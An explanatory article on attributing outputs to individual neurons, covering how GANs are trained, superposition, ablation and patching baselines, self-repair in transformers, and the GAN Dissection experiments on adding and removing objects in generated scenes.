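# Attributing Outputs to Neurons in Deep Networks and Adversarially Trained Pairs

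## Neurons, layers and adversarial pairs

Neuron attribution is the study of which internal parts of a trained neural network produced a particular feature of its output, such as the trees in a generated photograph or the word "Rome" at the end of a sentence. It is part of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks. An automatic procedure trains the network by adjusting millions of numbers until the outputs are good enough, and no engineer writes the internal steps or assigns a job to any one number. Attribution becomes harder in a generative adversarial network (GAN), where two networks train against each other and the final state of each depends on what the other did during training.

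### From random numbers to an image

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, which the next layer takes in. A neuron is one entry in that new list. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function φ:

a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, which then stay fixed while the activation a changes with the input. For example, a neuron might have weights 0.5 and −1, a constant of 0.5, and the common nonlinearity that turns negative numbers into zero. If its inputs are 2 and 1, its activation is 0.5. If they are 0 and 1, the sum is −0.5, so the activation is zero.

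Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, or did until recently. A convolutional layer applies each of its small sets of weights at every position of a grid. Each set produces a map with one number per position, called a channel or feature map. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) treats each channel, with its entire map, as one neuron (or unit), and this convention is still used for convolutional networks.

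*Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) lists the layers of its generator in order. The input is 512 random numbers. The first layer turns them into 512 channels on a 4 × 4 grid, and the second recombines those channels. The network then doubles the grid to 8 × 8, applies two more layers, and repeats these steps up to 1024 × 1024, while the number of channels falls from 512 to 16. A last layer mixes the 16 channels into red, green and blue. The channels in the 18 layers before it add up to 5,088. Counting every grid position separately would give about 66 million activations per image, so counting channels is more practical.

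Bau and colleagues split a generator of this kind at a chosen layer. If z stands for the random numbers, r for all the activations at the layer and x for the image, then r = h(z) and x = f(r). The later layers f receive only r, so r must contain all the information that determines whether the image has a tree in it. This doesn't tell us how the neurons of r divide that information. Neurons seldom correspond one-to-one with objects, because a neuron can respond to several unrelated things (a polysemantic neuron) and a layer can represent more features than it has neurons (superposition).

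### The adversarial objective and one round of training

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method of training a generator G together with a second network, the discriminator D. The discriminator takes in an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. A single quantity governs both networks:

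V(G, D) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average (E) is taken over real images x and the second over random inputs z. V is high when the discriminator gives real images values near 1 and generated images values near 0. Training changes the discriminator's weights to maximise V and the generator's weights to minimise it. The generator appears only in the second term, so it can lower V only by producing images that the discriminator gives higher values.

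One round of training runs in this order:

1. Draw a batch of random inputs, turn them into images with the generator, and draw a batch of real images.
2. Compute V on both batches and move the discriminator's weights a small step in the direction that raises V. The generator's weights do not move.
3. Draw a fresh batch of random inputs and generate images from them.
4. Pass these images through the discriminator and move the generator's weights a small step in the direction that lowers V. This time the discriminator's weights do not move.

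Goodfellow and colleagues allow several discriminator steps for each generator step, though they used one in their own experiments.

The discriminator's step raises V and the generator's step lowers it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the discriminator outputs 0.8 on a real image and 0.3 on a generated one. With natural logarithms, V is log 0.8 + log 0.7, or −0.58. A discriminator step moves the outputs to 0.85 and 0.2, which raises V to −0.39. A generator step then changes the generated image so that the discriminator's output on it rises to 0.4, and V falls to −0.67.

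In step 4 the generator receives a gradient, not a real image. The gradient measures how V would change if each pixel of the generator's own image changed slightly. The discriminator's weights determine that gradient, so anything the generator learns about the shape of trees comes through the discriminator. The discriminator also depends on the generator, because half of its training images come from the generator. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the set-up as a game rather than an ordinary optimisation problem because each network's loss depends on weights that its own updates cannot change.

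For any fixed generator, Goodfellow and colleagues proved, the best possible discriminator outputs

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data(x) is the probability density of x among real images and p_g(x) its density among generated ones. If the two distributions match, D* is ½ everywhere and V equals −log 4, about −1.39, the lowest value a generator can reach against a perfect discriminator. A discriminator in that state would treat all images alike and send back no gradient, so its final weights could be a poor record of the pressures that shaped the generator. The convergence proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Real training meets neither condition, and it is notoriously unstable.

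Early in training, the generated images are bad and the discriminator's output on them is close to 0. There, log(1 − D(G(z))) barely changes with the discriminator's raw score (the number before it is squeezed into the range 0 to 1). In the original paper, Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, and most later work adopted this change. At an output of 0.01, the slope with respect to the raw score has size 0.01 under the original loss and 0.99 under the replacement.

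### Output features, and what it means for a neuron to produce one

An attribution method explains an output feature, which is any property of the output that can be measured as a number. For an image, one such feature is the number of pixels labelled "tree". Bau and colleagues get these labels from a separate segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to the object it belongs to. Any mistakes the network makes carry over into the measurement.

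For text, the usual feature is a logit. A language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. After "The Colosseum is in", the logit of "Rome" is an output feature. The gap between the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" is another, and it equals the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. If the gap grows by 1, the probability of "Rome" divided by that of "Paris" grows by a factor of about 2.7.

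Once the feature is a number, researchers can find which neurons correlate with it by observation alone. They generate many images and check whether a neuron's map is high where the trees are. In a generator of dining rooms, Bau and colleagues found a neuron whose high region matched the tables with an overlap of 0.34 (the shared area divided by the combined area) over 1,000 images. They also warn that a neuron with a high correlation might not cause the object. Later layers may not use the neuron, or it may represent something that tends to appear with the object, as grass does with trees.

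Observation cannot establish whether a neuron causes the feature on this input. To test this, one keeps the random numbers the same, changes the neuron's activation, reruns the remaining layers and recounts the tree pixels, which gives an answer for that image only.

Showing that a neuron causes trees in general requires repeating the intervention on many images and averaging the results, but the average can hide differences between images. If switching off one neuron removes 900 tree pixels from one image in ten and none from the others, while switching off another removes 90 from every image, both have an average effect of 90, but only the second reliably helps the network draw trees. A neuron that adds trees to some images and removes them from others could have an average effect of zero. The average also depends on which images are included, so a result from images of churches may not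 hold for kitchens.

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with a fixed value, such as zero or its mean over a dataset, to see what changes. Activation patching replaces the activation with the value the same neuron takes on another input. A baseline is the reference value or input against which a method measures a contribution.

Published usage is looser than this. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, counts ablation to zero or to the mean as forms of activation patching. It therefore helps to check which replacement value an experiment used, because the choice can change the result a good deal. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 3 on some image and each unit of activation adds 10 tree pixels, ablation to zero removes 30 pixels. If the neuron's mean is 2, ablation to the mean removes 10. Patching in an activation of 5 from a more wooded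 image adds 20. All three figures are correct, each relative to a different baseline.

For language models, *PatchLens* (2026) describes patching as three runs. The model first completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the experimenter stores its activations. It then completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with its stored value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the sentence names. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that such a test misses what the two prompts have in common. Both are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so the swap cannot reveal the components that register the language or the kind of statement. They add that patching results do not show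 how the model handles prompts unlike those in the experiment.

### Adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

*Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*, a survey by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports that diffusion models have replaced GANs as the dominant method of high-quality image generation. Diffusion models start from noise and remove it over many steps. They train more stably than GANs and cover the variety of the data better, but they are slower. An early and influential version needed 1,000 steps per image, while a GAN needs one pass through the generator. Most current uses of adversarial training exploit this difference in speed.

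Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) redesigned the GAN in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*. The loss of their model, R3GAN, compares the discriminator's score for each generated image with its score for a real one, and penalises steep discriminator gradients on both. The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images as a pretrained network represents them; lower is better. On face photographs at 256 × 256 pixels, R3GAN reached 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, the older GAN it was developed from. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it reached 2.09 at 64 × 64 pixels with one network evaluation, while a diffusion model called EDM reached 2.23 with 79. Huang and colleagues had not tested R3GAN on ImageNet at higher resolution or on generating images from text. *Beyond Data Scarcity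 Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) applies the design to images of embryos.

Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, used a similar loss on ImageNet at 256 × 256 and reported an FID of 2.18, generating each image in one pass. They replaced convolutions with transformer layers, the type that language models use. They used ablation to diagnose an early problem. Removing the first blocks of the generator barely changed its images, so a large part of the network was contributing little. To correct this, they added training signals at intermediate layers.

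The more active line of work uses adversarial losses to speed up diffusion models. A student model, often a copy of a slow pretrained teacher, is trained to produce an image in one or a few steps. A discriminator compares the student's images with real images or with the teacher's. *NitroFusion2* (2026) still uses the 2014 objective almost unchanged, but first adds the same level of noise to both sets of images. Its discriminator is a frozen diffusion model with small trainable heads, a design that *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) describes as common practice.

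Many of these systems combine the adversarial loss with other losses. A fast image decoder in *Accelerating Diffusion Decoders via Multi-Scale Sampling and One-Step Distillation* (2026), for instance, trains on a weighted sum of reconstruction, perceptual and adversarial terms. Li, You and Huang (2026), in *ROAD*, argue that the adversarial loss has been limited to a supporting role by weak discriminators, not by the method itself. With an adversarial loss alone, they turned two text-to-image models, SDXL and SD3.5-M, into one-step generators with FIDs of 11.03 and 13.73 on a set of captioned photographs, better than the multi-step originals. Xu and Wang (2026), in *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach*, first train the student to imitate its teacher, then switch to an adversarial loss with an added classification term, alternating one discriminator update with one generator update. The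 student reaches an FID of 1.15 in two steps and 1.11 in three on ImageNet at 256 × 256.

*One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports an FID of 1.29 on the same benchmark, generating in one step without adversarial training or a teacher. Small differences in FID should be read with some caution, because Huang and colleagues note that a discriminator built on an ImageNet classifier can lower FID without any improvement that people notice. It is less clear how far this applies to the other pretrained networks now in use.

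For attribution, the shift from training both networks from scratch to adapting pretrained ones matters more than the scores. In R3GAN, both networks learn all their weights during adversarial training. The student networks of Li and colleagues and of Xu and Wang start with the weights of a trained diffusion model, and most of each discriminator is frozen. A neuron that generates trees in one of these students may well have done so before the first adversarial update, and only the discriminator's trainable parts can change in response to the student.

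## Why an output feature rarely belongs to one neuron

Even in a network trained alone, an output feature seldom comes from one neuron. Several neurons may do the same job, or have an effect only in combination. A neuron may also contribute to several unrelated features, and later layers may compensate for the loss of an earlier neuron. Ablation can mislead in all of these cases, sometimes understating a neuron's importance and sometimes overstating it.

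### Redundancy and interaction

Two neurons are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that neurons a and b both have an activation of 1, and that the output y depends on them in one of two ways:

y = min(1, a + b)

y = ab

Either way, y is 1. Ablation to zero then gives these outputs:

| | y = min(1, a + b) | y = ab |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate a | 1 | 0 |
| Ablate b | 1 | 0 |
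| Ablate both | 0 | 0 |

Under the first formula, each neuron can produce the full output by itself. Because of this redundancy, anyone who ablated the neurons one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Under the second formula, ablating either neuron removes the whole output, so the separate effects sum to 2 even though the output is 1. Each neuron is necessary, but we cannot say that each produced 100% of the output.

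The interaction between two neurons is the part of their joint effect that the separate effects leave out. If Δ is the amount by which the output falls, then

I(a, b) = Δ(a and b) − Δ(a) − Δ(b)

This comes to 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the first formula, 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the second, and 0 for y = a + b. The result also depends on the baseline. If both neurons have a mean of 0.5, ablating both to the mean leaves min(1, a + b) at 1, so even the joint test shows no effect.

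A group of n neurons has 2ⁿ subsets, so testing all of them is practical only for small groups. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of each 12-neuron group studied in three small language models. Yavuz gave the models questions that required two steps, such as getting from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to Paris. Yavuz also asked the first step as a separate question and patched the activations of 12 influential neurons from that run into the run on the full question. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer ("France") to the correct one. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

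The full group was rarely necessary. The smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had between one and eight neurons, and in 17 of the 28 cases, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could change it. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the correct answer's logit led by less than 4, and in 4 of 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data, and so treats this last result as exploratory.

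Even so, only 22 of 2,112 pairs had large interactions. The two findings are compatible because the gap between the logits was close to a scaled sum of the neurons' effects, while the answer depends only on which logit is higher. For example, if the gap is 4 and four neurons can each lower it by 3, any two of them are enough to change the answer, and the other two become unnecessary. The same neurons can therefore look additive when one measures the logits and redundant when one measures the output word.

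Other studies also find redundancy. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, describe six neurons that promote suitable words after the article "an", and removing any one of them does almost no damage. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports small circuits that can reproduce a prediction by themselves. On some prompts, though, ablating the circuit leaves much of the word's probability intact, so other pathways evidently support the same word.

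### Superposition

The two-neuron example has only one output feature. A polysemantic neuron raises a different problem, because ablating it can change several unrelated features at once. One explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which features share a smaller number of neurons.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in networks small enough to understand completely. The input x is a list of feature values. The network compresses it into a shorter list h and then tries to reconstruct it:

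h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a matrix of weights, Wᵀ is its transpose, b is a list of constants, and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. In the synthetic data, each feature is absent (zero) with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, with errors on more important features counting more.

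The simplest case has two features and one hidden number. The network can store both features by giving them opposite signs, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The first output is then ReLU(h) and the second is ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, h is 1 and the outputs are correctly 1 and 0. If only the second is present, with a value of 1, h is −1 and the outputs are correctly 0 and 1. If both are present at 1, they cancel and both outputs are incorrectly 0. This error, called interference, results from storing both features in one number.

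Whether two features should share a hidden number depends on how often they occur together. Suppose that they are equally important and that each is present with probability p, independently of the other. The expected squared error from sharing is p²/3. The alternative is to reserve the hidden number for one feature and always guess the average for the other, which gives an expected error of p/3 − p²/4. At p = 0.1, sharing is much better because the features rarely occur together, with an error of 0.003 against 0.031. When both features are always present, sharing is much worse, with an error of 0.33 against 0.083.

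In a network with five features and two hidden numbers, Elhage and colleagues saw the arrangement change as the features became rarer. When all features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so reading out one feature also picks up about 0.31 of its neighbour. A negative constant in b can remove these small contributions. The more distant features contribute negative amounts, which the ReLU removes when no other feature is present.

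In the pentagon, each of the two hidden numbers carries information about several features, and most features depend on both numbers. Ablating either number therefore disturbs nearly every reconstruction. A feature belongs to a single number only if its direction lies exactly along one axis.

Superposition can also take another form. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a hypothetical model in which each of 100 neurons represents one feature of Python code and one of romance novels, and no two neurons share a feature. Ablating one of these neurons on a Python file would isolate the effect of its Python feature, since the romance feature is absent. The neuron's second role would appear only on other texts.

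It is still unclear how much of this carries over to large networks, and Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The hidden numbers in their toy model have no nonlinearity of their own, so they are not quite neurons, although the team also got small networks to compute absolute values in superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and notes that polysemantic neurons can appear even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Researchers also disagree about how polysemantic neurons are. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) trace some of the apparent overlap to neurons that respond to a word form such as "bank" in all its meanings. Interference can also be helpful. According to *From Data Statistics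 to Feature Geometry* (2026), features that tend to occur together can be arranged so that their overlap strengthens the signal.

### Compensation by later layers

Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. The model computes its logits from the final sum. Attention layers, which consist of separate units called heads, move information between positions in the text. MLP layers, which contain the neurons, process each position separately.

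There are two ways to measure a component's importance. The direct effect is the change in the output when the component's activation changes and all other components keep their original values. The total effect is the change in the output when downstream components recompute their values in response. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect.

A component's direct effect on a logit can differ greatly from the effect of ablating it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of an early component that adds some amount to a logit and a later one that subtracts 0.7 of that amount. If the early component adds 1, its direct effect is 1, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.3 because the subtraction disappears too.

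In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that, for most layers and prompts, ablating a layer had a smaller total effect than direct effect. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, since an ablation might also break later layers. They tested Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 prompts asking for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, using 15 replacements, and measured the direct effect of each later layer before and after.

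When an attention layer was removed, the model compensated in two ways. In the examples studied, a later attention layer contributed more to the model's preferred answer, which is called the Hydra effect, and late MLP layers that normally lower that answer's logit lowered it less. Around the middle of the network, where these effects were strongest, they together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected was the cause.

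Rushing and Nanda extended the work to individual attention heads and to general text, including a million tokens for the model Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect when a head is ablated. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

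Part of the compensation came from the network dividing the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Removing a head's contribution usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they advise against treating the figure as precise. Another part came from small sets of neurons that had been counteracting the head's effect and did so less after its removal. Rushing and Nanda thought it unlikely that self-repair has a single clear explanation.

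Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. They gave four language models pairs of true and false statements to judge. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of simply ablating these neurons, they moved them in steps from their normal activation (λ = 1), through the midpoint between the true and false versions (λ = 0), to the activation from the opposite statement (λ = −1). A backup that switches on when the signal is lost would stay constant for a while and then rise. They observed something close to a straight line:

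E(λ) = own + γλ

E is a later component's contribution to the verdict, "own" is the part that does not depend on the core neurons, and the slope γ measures how strongly the contribution depends on them. A negative slope means that the component counteracts the core neurons, including in the intact model. Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two intermediate values with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

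If this is right, ablation mostly releases an opposition that already existed, as in the 0.7 example. The evidence is good for this one task, and seven of ten attention heads in a well-studied GPT-2 circuit fitted the same law. However, Ahmad and colleagues selected the 81 components because their weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that more than one process may be involved. As ten retrieval heads were removed from Pythia-410M one at a time, the contribution of backup heads rose and the suppression from other heads fell almost to zero. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads did not reproduce the backup response. These results look less like a fixed opposition between two components, though they come from only one model.

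Compensation also occurs outside text models, but it isn't universal. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) finds it in a vision model, where it depends on what the ablated block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) studies models for tabular data and finds that one of them, TabPFN(2.5), typically failed to recover from interventions on its early layers.

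### Why "which layer?" has no single answer

A network can set a feature in one layer, refine it in another and partly cancel it in a third. Suppose layer 1 of a small network sends a signal to layer 2 but does not change the output directly. Layer 2 responds by adding 3 to a logit, and layer 3 subtracts a third of that amount, which leaves the logit at 2. The table shows how much the logit falls when each layer's output is set to zero.

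| | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Layer 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Layer 3 | −1 | −1 |

Layer 2 is responsible and layer 1 did nothing if we measure direct effects, but the two are equally important if we measure total effects. The direct effects sum to the actual logit of 2. The total effects sum to 3 because removing either layer 1 or layer 2 eliminates the same contribution, so it is counted twice. McGrath and colleagues found that Chinchilla's early layers resembled layer 1, with large total effects and almost no direct effect.

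Cancellation also happens without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the average similarity between neighbouring layers was about −0.2, with the cancellation mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show the pattern. When the researchers increased a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. The next layer reversed some directions almost entirely and reinforced others, so a feature that is clearly present after one layer may be gone after the next.

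An image generator built as a plain chain of layers has no running sum. A middle layer can affect the image only through the layers after it, so its direct effect is zero by definition. For such a network, the useful measure is the layer's total effect, which is how the image changes when the layer changes.

### Dependence on the input

The effect of ablating a neuron on an output feature can change with the input. If b is 0 instead of 1 in the two-neuron example, a is no longer redundant under y = min(1, a + b), so ablating it removes the whole output. Under y = ab, the output is already zero, so ablating a changes nothing.

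In trained networks too, a neuron's effect depends on the context. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. Yavuz's groups of neurons kept their effect when the question was reworded, but their effect on other questions was much weaker. Bau and colleagues found that activating an image generator's neurons for doors adds no door in some parts of a picture.

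A neuron with the same effect on every input can be misleading in another way. In a separate experiment on capital cities, Yavuz set a group of 12 neurons to zero, and the correct answer's lead fell by 27%, and by 24% on new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The model needed these neurons to answer, but there was no sign that they carried information about which city was correct.

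## Switching units on and off in an image generator

Image generators are convenient for testing what individual units do because a program can count the pixels an object covers in a generated picture. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues ran such tests on Progressive GANs, the generators described earlier that double their grid from 4 × 4 upwards. Each generator had learned from photographs of a single type of scene, such as churches, kitchens or living rooms. The researchers first looked for units whose feature maps matched the objects in the images, then changed those units and measured the effect on the objects.

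### Matching units to concepts

A unit's feature map is much coarser than the image. In the fourth layer of these generators it has 8 × 8 entries, while the image has 256 × 256 pixels, so the first step is to enlarge the map to the size of the image. The next is to mark every pixel where the enlarged map exceeds a threshold. A segmentation network separately marks the pixels that show a given concept, such as a tree. If A is the first set of pixels and S is the second, the match between unit and concept is the overlap measure used earlier, called intersection over union (IoU):

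IoU = E|A ∩ S| / E|A ∪ S|

The vertical bars denote the number of pixels in a region, and E denotes the average over many generated images. For example, if on average the unit's marked region covers 12,000 pixels, trees cover 8,000, and 5,000 pixels are in both, the IoU is 5,000 / 15,000, or 0.33.

Because a low threshold would mark the whole image and a high one almost nothing, Bau and colleagues used a separate set of images to choose a threshold for each unit and concept. They chose the one that was most informative about whether a pixel belongs to the concept, as measured by the ratio of mutual information to joint entropy. The sequel, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), simplified this step by marking the highest 1% of each unit's activations, whatever the concept. Both papers label each unit with the concept that has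 the highest IoU.

A unit needs only a small overlap with a concept to receive its label. The 2018 paper treats an IoU above 0.05 as a confident match, and two regions of equal size reach that value when they share just under a tenth of their area. The best units overlap far more, and one in a living-room generator matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29, close to the 0.34 of the dining-table unit mentioned earlier. Many units also match the same concept. In the layers that contain these two units, 65 of 512 units matched sofas and 31 of 512 matched tables or parts of tables.

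The kind of concept a unit matches depends on its layer. In a living-room generator with 14 internal convolutional layers, almost no units in the first layer matched an object, though two tended to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 contained many units for objects and their parts, and from layer 10 onwards the units matched materials, edges and colours. In the 2020 paper's kitchen generator, matches peaked at the fifth layer, where 19 units matched whole objects, 41 matched parts, six matched colours and one matched a material. In a scene classifier from the same paper, object units were most common in the last convolutional layers. Unlike the classifier's units, which respond to objects already in the picture, a generator's units are active before the picture exists and help to produce it.

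### Measuring the effect of a set of units

To test whether matching units also cause the object, Bau and colleagues split the activations at a chosen layer into a set of units U and the rest, and made two altered versions of each image:

x_a = f(0, rest), with U ablated

x_i = f(k, rest), with U inserted

As before, f stands for the later layers. Here, ablation sets each unit to zero, and insertion sets each unit to a constant k, the unit's mean activation where the concept appears. Either change can apply to the whole feature map or only to some positions in it.

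The average causal effect (ACE) of U on a concept c is

ACE = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

where s_c is 1 at a pixel that the segmentation network labels c and 0 elsewhere, and the average runs over images and positions. Bau and colleagues then divide by the concept's share of pixels in unaltered images, so that rare and common objects can be compared.

Suppose trees normally cover 25% of the pixels, inserting the units raises this to 60%, and ablating them lowers it to 10%. The ACE is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, or 2 after dividing by the normal 25%. If the units could remove trees but not add them, insertion would leave coverage at 25%, and the ACE would be 0.15, or 0.6 after dividing. Sets of units that can both add and remove an object therefore score higher.

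### Why a continuous mask

Objects tended to depend on more than one unit, so the task is to find the set of units with the largest effect. A layer of 512 units contains about 4 × 10³⁵ different sets of 20, too many to test. Testing each unit alone and taking the best 20 would be feasible, but it would miss redundant units.

Bau and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no choice with a mask α that gives every unit a number between 0 and 1. A unit with a value of 0 stays as it is, a unit with a value of 1 changes completely, and a unit with a value of 0.3 moves 30% of the way:

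ablation: (1 − α)r

insertion: αk + (1 − α)r

The output now varies gradually with the mask, so gradient descent can adjust all 512 numbers at once. It minimises

−ACE(α) + λ‖α‖₂

where the second term penalises large masks because the aim is a small set. At the end, the 20 largest values stay and the others become zero.

In the redundant pair described earlier, y = min(1, a + b) with both activations at 1, ablating either unit alone leaves y at 1, but adjusting both mask values together can lower it. With mask values of 1 and 0.5, the remaining activations sum to 0.5, so y is 0.5. Raising the second value lowers y further, so gradient descent can keep raising it until both units are removed. With mask values of 0.4 and 0.4, the remaining activations sum to 1.2, so y stays at 1 and its gradient is zero.

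The starting point can therefore matter. Bau and colleagues set each unit's initial value in proportion to its IoU, with the best-matching unit at 1. Most of the sky in a church photograph provides no information about doors, so they also chose the positions selectively. Half of the positions contained the object, and the other half did not but would have contained it if every unit were set to k. Gradient descent is still not guaranteed to find the best set of units, and cutting the mask to 20 units may discard some that mattered.

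### What ablation removed and what it left

The clearest success was in removing visual defects. For each of the 512 units in the fourth layer, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images, out of 1,000, that activated it most. In about ten minutes, they picked out 20 units whose images had obvious artifacts. They also describe an automatic way to find such units. Setting the 20 units to zero reduced the FID, the distance between the statistics of real and generated images, from 43.16 to 27.14, while zeroing 20 random units left it at 43.17. People comparing the altered images with the originals judged the altered one more realistic 72.4% of the time, against 49.9% for random units.

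The random-unit control shows that the gain did not come simply from having fewer units. The size of the gain is harder to generalise, because Bau and colleagues measured it on 10,000 images in which the artifact units were highly active. It therefore applies to the images most likely to have defects, not to the generator's average output.

In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues ranked the units of a church generator by their IoU with trees, without the optimised mask, and set the top 20 to zero. Over 10,000 random images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%, while buildings and other objects stayed the same. The units chosen by observation therefore do help to produce trees. But nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so these 20 units are not the only source of trees.

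Walls and windows appeared where trees vanished, as if they had been behind the trees. Bau and colleagues conclude that the generator computes more detail than the final image needs and has learned a model of the scene that goes beyond visible pixels. This is plausible, but the images alone aren't enough to confirm it. The other 492 units may already have specified a wall at that spot, or the later layers may have filled the gap with whatever usually stands next to the visible parts of a church.

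Other objects were harder to remove. In a generator of conference rooms, ablating 20 units per object removed most of the people, curtains and windows in 1,000 images. Tables and chairs became smaller and fewer but rarely disappeared. The result also depended on the scene, since windows in bedrooms were as hard to remove as tables and chairs in conference rooms. In some scenes, the windows only shrank or were replaced by similar objects such as paintings.

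Bau and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of removing an object depends on how consistently it appears in training photographs of that kind of room, as chairs do in conference rooms and windows do in bedrooms. If so, the later layers can use the rest of the room to draw a chair, even without the chair units. A simpler explanation is redundancy. The dining-room generator had 31 units for tables in one layer, so removing 20 leaves at least 11, which may be enough for the later layers to draw a smaller table. Both explanations could be true, and ablating larger sets of units would help to distinguish them.

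Bau and colleagues found a unit in the kitchen generator whose peak activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would contain a large window. But the generator often drew large windows while this unit was inactive, so other units can probably produce them too.

### Why a door cannot appear in the sky

Inserting units revealed more about the later layers than ablating them did. Bau and colleagues set 20 door units in the fourth layer of a church generator to the same fixed values at a single position of the feature map. On a building, this usually produced a door whose size, orientation, material and style suited the building. Sometimes it only enlarged an existing door. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree.

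The 2020 paper repeated the test at every position in 10,000 images, setting the units to a level they exceed only 1% of the time. Doors were easy to add to buildings, especially on top of an existing window, but almost impossible to add to trees or sky.

Each later layer combines all the channels at a position with those at neighbouring positions. The effect of the 20 door units therefore depends on what the other units represent there, and the door units do not contain a finished picture of a door. To see where the difference arises, Bau and colleagues measured how much the insertion changed each later layer, relative to the usual size of its activations. The effect of the same small change at layer 4 grew through the following layers and peaked at layer 12, and it was larger on buildings than near trees or in the sky.

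This shows that the layers after layer 4 determine whether the door appears, but not how. They might cancel a door in the sky, or they might fail to amplify it because the activations that normally accompany a door are missing. Bau and colleagues left this question open.

### Dependence on the segmentation network

All these measurements rely on the segmentation network. The version used in 2018 recognised 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. If a unit represents something outside this list, the method cannot identify it or measure the unit's effect on it.

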